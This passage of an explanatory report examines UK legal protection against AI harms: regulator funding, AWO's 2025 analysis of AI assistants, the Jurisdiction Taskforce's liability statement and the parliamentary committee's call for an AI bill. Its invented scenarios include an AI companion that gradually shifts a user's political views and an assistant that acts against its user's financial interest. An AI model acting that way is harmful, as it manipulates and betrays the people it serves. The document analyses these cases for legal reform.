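Rights have changed piecemeal, without the kind of review that the Institute wanted. Since 19 June 2026, a new statutory system has governed data protection complaints (Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). Organisations must give people a way to complain and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Complaining this way is easier than suing, but the new system does not let the ICO award compensation.

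The biggest improvement for the worker may come from the Employment Rights Act 2025, which is not about AI. It will give many people on zero-hours and low-hours contracts a right to reasonable notice of their shifts, and to payment if the employer cancels a shift at short notice. Ministers planned to bring these rights into force in 2027. The rights would apply whether a manager or a computer drew up the rota, and they address the general working conditions for which AWO found no legal claim.

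### Money for regulators

The Institute asked for much more funding for the ICO and the EHRC because AWO did not think they could enforce the law reliably. It pointed out that regulators in fields such as civil aviation, medicines and rail had annual budgets of tens of millions of pounds or more, and argued that regulating AI would need similar spending.

The Government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. It offered £10 million to help regulators develop research and tools for dealing with AI, and asked leading regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It kept the five principles non-statutory because it thought legislating too early could hold back innovation and produce rules that soon went out of date. In December 2025 there was still no timetable for an AI bill (Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot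 harms*).

The £10 million was far less than the Institute had in mind. If the 13 or more regulators with some responsibility for AI had shared it equally, each would have received a one-off payment of less than £800,000.

The EHRC had complained in 2023 that its new AI responsibilities came without funding. On 4 February 2026 Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions. She said this amounted to a real-terms cut of 35% over ten years, and she expected only a small increase in the next financial year. On her figure, the EHRC would need about £9 million more a year to reverse that cut. The Government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC.

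Stephenson said that the EHRC was held back in dealing with biased AI more by limited capacity than by limited powers. It can demand the data behind a system that appears to discriminate, but it can pursue only a limited number of cases. She said that with more money it would look at areas with weaker regulation, including social security. She described how the tax authority had used data to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the claimants had not permanently left. The EHRC's lack of money therefore limits its work in the part of government where AWO had found the weakest protection.

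Malcolm was more positive about the ICO. He said it could always do more with more money, but that its job was to put its resources where they had the most effect. It works with developers early so that they build data protection into their products. He thought its legal duty to consider economic growth did not have to conflict with protecting people. *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, by Linkomies, likewise gives the ICO's two aims as public trust in AI and legal certainty for businesses.

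Early advice can prevent harm across many products at once, but it mainly reaches firms that want to cooperate. For other firms, the 2025 data act gives the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and to make an organisation pay for an independent technical report on its system. Such a report could show how a lender's software turns a voice into a score, which an applicant could not discover alone. The ICO and the EHRC still cannot veto an AI product before its launch.

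The ICO has used its existing powers more forcefully since the four small fines of 2021–22. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 for misusing children's data, and the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025 for security failures. In the case closest to AWO's scenarios, in February 2024, it imposed no fine but ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because the company had not shown that this was necessary when it could have used ID cards. The order protected workers from an intrusive system, but it concerned biometric identification, where the law is strictest. An unfair rota would be much harder to challenge on the same grounds.

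Andrew Breeze, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, told the same hearing that Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and the resources to keep up with the technology. Like the FCA, Ofcom covers particular sectors, so it cannot help a warehouse worker or a benefits claimant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the committee in October 2025 that employment, recruitment and much of the public sector still had no regulator, according to Computer Weekly.

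## The 2025 analysis of AI assistants and the 2026 parliamentary report

In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned AWO again, this time to assess how well the law protects people who choose to use AI assistants. The Institute concluded that the law of England and Wales gives those people too little protection. Digital regulators and a taskforce of senior lawyers think existing law can handle most AI harms. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee disagreed and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The Government had not replied by 1 December.

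### Why the Institute returned to AWO

The 2023 scenarios mostly involved organisations using AI on people. The warehouse worker and the mortgage applicant did not choose the software that assessed them. Ruth chose to ask the benefits chatbot a question, but a government department ran it, so she could at least complain to a public body.

Companies have since released assistants that offer legal advice, therapy or companionship. *How can (A)I help?*, which introduces the Ada Lovelace Institute's project on assistants, notes that all the major technology companies had said they would build them, and that it was unclear how the companies would make them safe and accountable.

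The Institute calls these products Advanced AI Assistants. Its definition, which the law firm Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes, covers apps and integrations that run on foundation models, converse fluently, can adapt closely to the individual user, and are designed to take on human-like roles, such as therapist or lawyer.

The rules on automated decisions apply when an organisation uses software to decide something about a person. People who ask an assistant for advice usually make the decision themselves, so they have to rely on contract, consumer and negligence law instead.

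The Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation* in early December 2025, together with a legal analysis by Alex Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert of AWO. The analysis again used invented scenarios, this time four of them.

### The wellbeing assistant

A "mental wellbeing Assistant" seems emotionally attuned to its user but misses the signs that his mental health is getting worse. It never directs him to professional help, and he comes to depend on it and withdraws from other people.

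The strictest law that might apply is medical device law. Makers must meet safety requirements before selling a device, and a specialist regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, can take unsafe devices off the market. But software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating an illness. Julia Smakman, a researcher at the Institute who helped commission the analysis, wrote in Tech Policy Press that an assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to meet this test.

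The test makes some sense, since without it a diary app might need approval as a medical device. But it also lets a company avoid the rules largely through its choice of words, and a person in crisis may use the product the same way however the company markets it.

The user could also sue the developer for negligence. He would have to prove that the developer owed him a duty, fell below the required standard of care and so caused his injury. A court could judge a human therapist by what other responsible therapists would have done, but Smakman points out that assistants are too new to have a settled standard. The user would also need to have a recognised psychiatric illness, because English negligence law does not generally compensate people for loneliness or distress alone. And he would have to show that professional help would have made a difference.

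### The assistant that buys and invests

A personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments but makes choices that are not in her best financial interest. She loses money and some control over her spending.

Here the law depends on what the assistant buys. A company generally needs the FCA's permission to advise on or manage investments as a business. If it has permission, the user gets much the same protection as the mortgage applicant, including the Consumer Duty and the Financial Ombudsman Service. A company that invests people's money without permission is breaking the law, but its customers generally cannot use the Ombudsman and may have to go to court. None of these financial rules apply when the assistant picks an overpriced washing machine.

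For ordinary purchases she has to rely on consumer law. A company must not mislead its customers, for example by hiding the fact that sellers pay it to recommend their products. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. She would find it much harder to complain about an assistant that simply makes poor choices, because a company has no general duty to get its customers the best deal.

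A human agent who shopped on her behalf would owe her a duty of loyalty. Software cannot owe legal duties, and it is unclear whether the company behind it takes on the agent's duty instead. Smakman lists the legal status of assistants' "decisions" among the problems that existing law was not designed for. She adds that the law may expect users to have taken opportunities to limit their losses. A user who stopped checking her statements because she trusted the assistant could therefore have a weaker claim, even though the company designed the assistant to win her trust.

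### The legal advice assistant

A legal centre offers an AI assistant that helps legal aid recipients draft responses in housing and benefits cases. The assistant gives wrong advice, and a client loses income or a benefit.

The client's best claim is probably against the centre. Its solicitors answer to a professional regulator and must work to the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor. But in England and Wales only certain legal work, such as conducting a court case, is reserved for qualified lawyers. Anyone may give general legal advice, so neither the company that built the assistant nor a company that offers an assistant directly to the public needs a lawyer's licence.

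A claim against the developer would be difficult because the client probably has no contract with it and a court would have to decide what standard of care to apply. If the court compared the assistant with a competent solicitor, inventing a rule of housing law would be an obvious failure. If the court asked what a reasonable software developer would have done, the developer could reply that every developer's models sometimes make such errors. Smakman says it is not clear that failing to prevent such an error would breach the standard of care.

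### The companion that shifts political views

Someone talks to an AI companion about many things, including politics. It gradually reflects and reinforces one ideology, and his views become more intolerant.

The law offers the least protection in this case. Broadcasters must treat politics with due impartiality, but AI companions have no such duty. Election law mainly regulates campaigners and their spending. The Human Rights Act protects freedom of thought, but people can generally use it only against public bodies. The UK GDPR treats information about political opinions as special category data, so the company would normally need the user's explicit consent. If he gave that consent when he signed up, the company may have handled his data lawfully even if its product changed his political views.

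He may not think anything bad has happened to him, and a court would struggle to identify a loss. Much of the harm falls on other people, who have no claim against the company.

The law has good reason to be cautious here, since newspapers, friends and political parties also change people's opinions, and a general right to sue over that would threaten free speech. Smakman accepts that people already influence one another, but argues that the new element is a commercial relationship in which a company's product can learn about each user's beliefs and influence very large numbers of people, possibly with hidden interests. Her argument supports regulating how companies design companions more than it supports compensating individual users.

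### How the results compare with 2023

Wiggin quotes the Institute as saying that the law offers "insufficient protection" against the likely harms of assistants. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) uses a stronger phrase, "no meaningful protection". The milder wording fits the scenarios better because some law applies in all of them, and the investor could be quite well protected if the company has the FCA's permission. The Institute described the existing coverage as uncertain and an awkward fit.

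AWO used much the same method in 2025 as in 2023, but this time it assessed existing law and did not have to assume that a pending bill would pass. As in 2023, the cases cannot show how common the harm is.

In the 2023 analysis, the mortgage applicant had the best protection because his sector had a strong regulator. The 2025 scenarios show how easily a product can stay just outside such a sector. Medicine, finance and law all have regulators, but their strongest powers depend on thresholds, such as a medical purpose or a regulated investment, which creates what Smakman calls "an all-or-nothing situation".

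Harm from AI assistants is also hard to discover, but for a different reason. The mortgage applicant did not know that software had scored his voice. People who use an assistant know that they are dealing with AI, but they may trust it too much to notice its mistakes. Those who do notice still need evidence, and the UK GDPR entitles them only to general information about how the company processes their data, not to an explanation of why the assistant gave a particular answer.

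The Institute did not propose detailed reforms in the 2025 report. According to Wiggin, it planned to develop recommendations with others over the following months. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could require AI developers to give access to their models for testing, set conditions for releasing them and intervene after harm (MLex, 2026). Those proposals cover AI developers generally, and the Institute does not appear to have published separate proposals for assistants.

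### The view that existing law can cope

The regulators most concerned with assistants work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the ICO, the FCA, the CMA and Ofcom. According to the law firm Ashurst, all four hold that existing legal frameworks apply to agentic AI, meaning systems that can act with some independence to achieve a goal, such as an assistant that buys and invests. The members published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), after a public call for views, but said it did not indicate any regulator's current or future policy.

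The regulators are right that a company cannot escape the law by handing a task to software. This is consistent with AWO's finding that many laws apply to assistants, though AWO doubted whether those laws would help the user. The FCA has at least begun to look further ahead by commissioning the Mills Review of how advanced AI could reshape retail financial services by 2030.

A fuller defence of existing law comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. In January and February 2026, it consulted on a draft legal statement about liability for AI harms. The statement covers negligence, careless misstatements, defamation and liability for failing to use AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*.

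The Taskforce had published the final version by mid-August 2026, with its position largely unchanged (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)). It expects the existing law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) to decide most cases, with judges extending precedent step by step to new facts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the difficulties should be no greater than those that earlier new technologies caused.

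This is a serious argument, because judges developed the modern law of negligence in this way. They could settle the standard of care for a legal assistant without new legislation. The statement does not bind them, but it may well influence them, because the High Court adopted the Taskforce's earlier reasoning on cryptoassets in 2019.

The Taskforce also expanded its discussion of causation. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. In some cases, showing that the fault materially contributed to the harm is enough, which might help the user of the wellbeing assistant if his illness had several causes. Even so, the Law Gazette reported that the Taskforce warned that "liability gaps" may emerge because causation can be hard to prove when an autonomous system makes the decision.

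The Taskforce and AWO disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Judges can develop the law only if somebody brings a case. A business that has lost millions may sue, but a person who has lost a few hundred pounds on bad purchases almost certainly won't. Uncertainty about the legal standard discourages claims further, because the first claimant risks having to pay the other side's costs. Flexible negligence principles also do little for the companion's user, who has suffered no loss that the courts recognise.

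### The Joint Committee's inquiry

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protects human rights when organisations use AI. Ravi Naik of AWO appeared at the hearing on 2 July with David Leslie, an AI ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025)). Naik made similar arguments to those in AWO's 2023 work.

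Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave evidence to the committee on 29 October, about a month before *The Regulation of Delegation* appeared. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that AI was regulated "only incidentally and not well". The committee also heard that the Government's promised AI bill was likely to be too narrow to manage the effects of recent systems. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

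Another witness, whose evidence UK Parliament also published, defended the current approach. The witness argued that organisations have the same legal responsibilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method, and that the task is to help public bodies apply existing law.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee found the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and people whose harms no regulator covers cannot get redress.

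These findings are close to AWO's, but that does not show that AWO influenced them. Many other witnesses and organisations had made similar criticisms.

The committee put more emphasis on AI developers than AWO had in 2023. It thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are worse placed to prevent harm. The legal centre, for example, may have to compensate a client for errors in a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

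The main recommendations appear in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wanted a bill that would:

- ban some uses of AI outright, after a public consultation on the details
- require approval in advance for other uses with a high risk of harming human rights
- make developers and users of AI carry out checks in proportion to their role and the risk
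- oblige organisations to state when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people
- create a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing

It also called for stronger safeguards for automated decisions, only months after the 2025 data act loosened the rules. It said a "human in the loop" was not enough unless that person was meaningfully involved.

These changes would help some of AWO's invented people more than others. Under the duty to disclose AI, the mortgage applicant could learn that software had assessed him. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that one of the committee's 20 recommendations was to ban systems that infer people's emotions. This ban might cover the lender's tool if it judged his emotional state from his voice. Checks by developers could make the wellbeing assistant safer before anyone used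 it.

Disclosure would do little for people who use assistants, since they already know they are using AI. The committee suggested banning subliminal techniques, but an AI companion can change someone's political views through open conversation. The new regulator would be a central contact point for concerns, which resembles part of the Institute's 2023 proposal for an AI ombudsman. People who have lost money would also need a body that can order compensation.

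The committee accepted that AI can bring economic growth and benefits for human rights, and it wanted lighter duties for low-risk systems. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, thought no country yet had an approach to AI law that was fit for purpose.

### The Government's position in late 2026

The Government had two months to reply. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The charity and other organisations and experts wrote to the Prime Minister and the AI minister to complain about the continued failure to regulate. The Government had still not replied on 1 December 2026.

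AI has nevertheless become more prominent in government. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. Narayan held a more junior AI post under the previous Prime Minister, and the committee hoped this continuity would keep its evidence useful.

On 30 November Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

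There is a case for that order, because many of the largest developers are foreign and would find common rules easier to follow. The proposed compact would also cover independent checks and incident disclosure, which could give British regulators better information. But international principles alone do not give anyone in Britain a right to sue, so Parliament would still have to legislate before the people in AWO's scenarios gained new rights.
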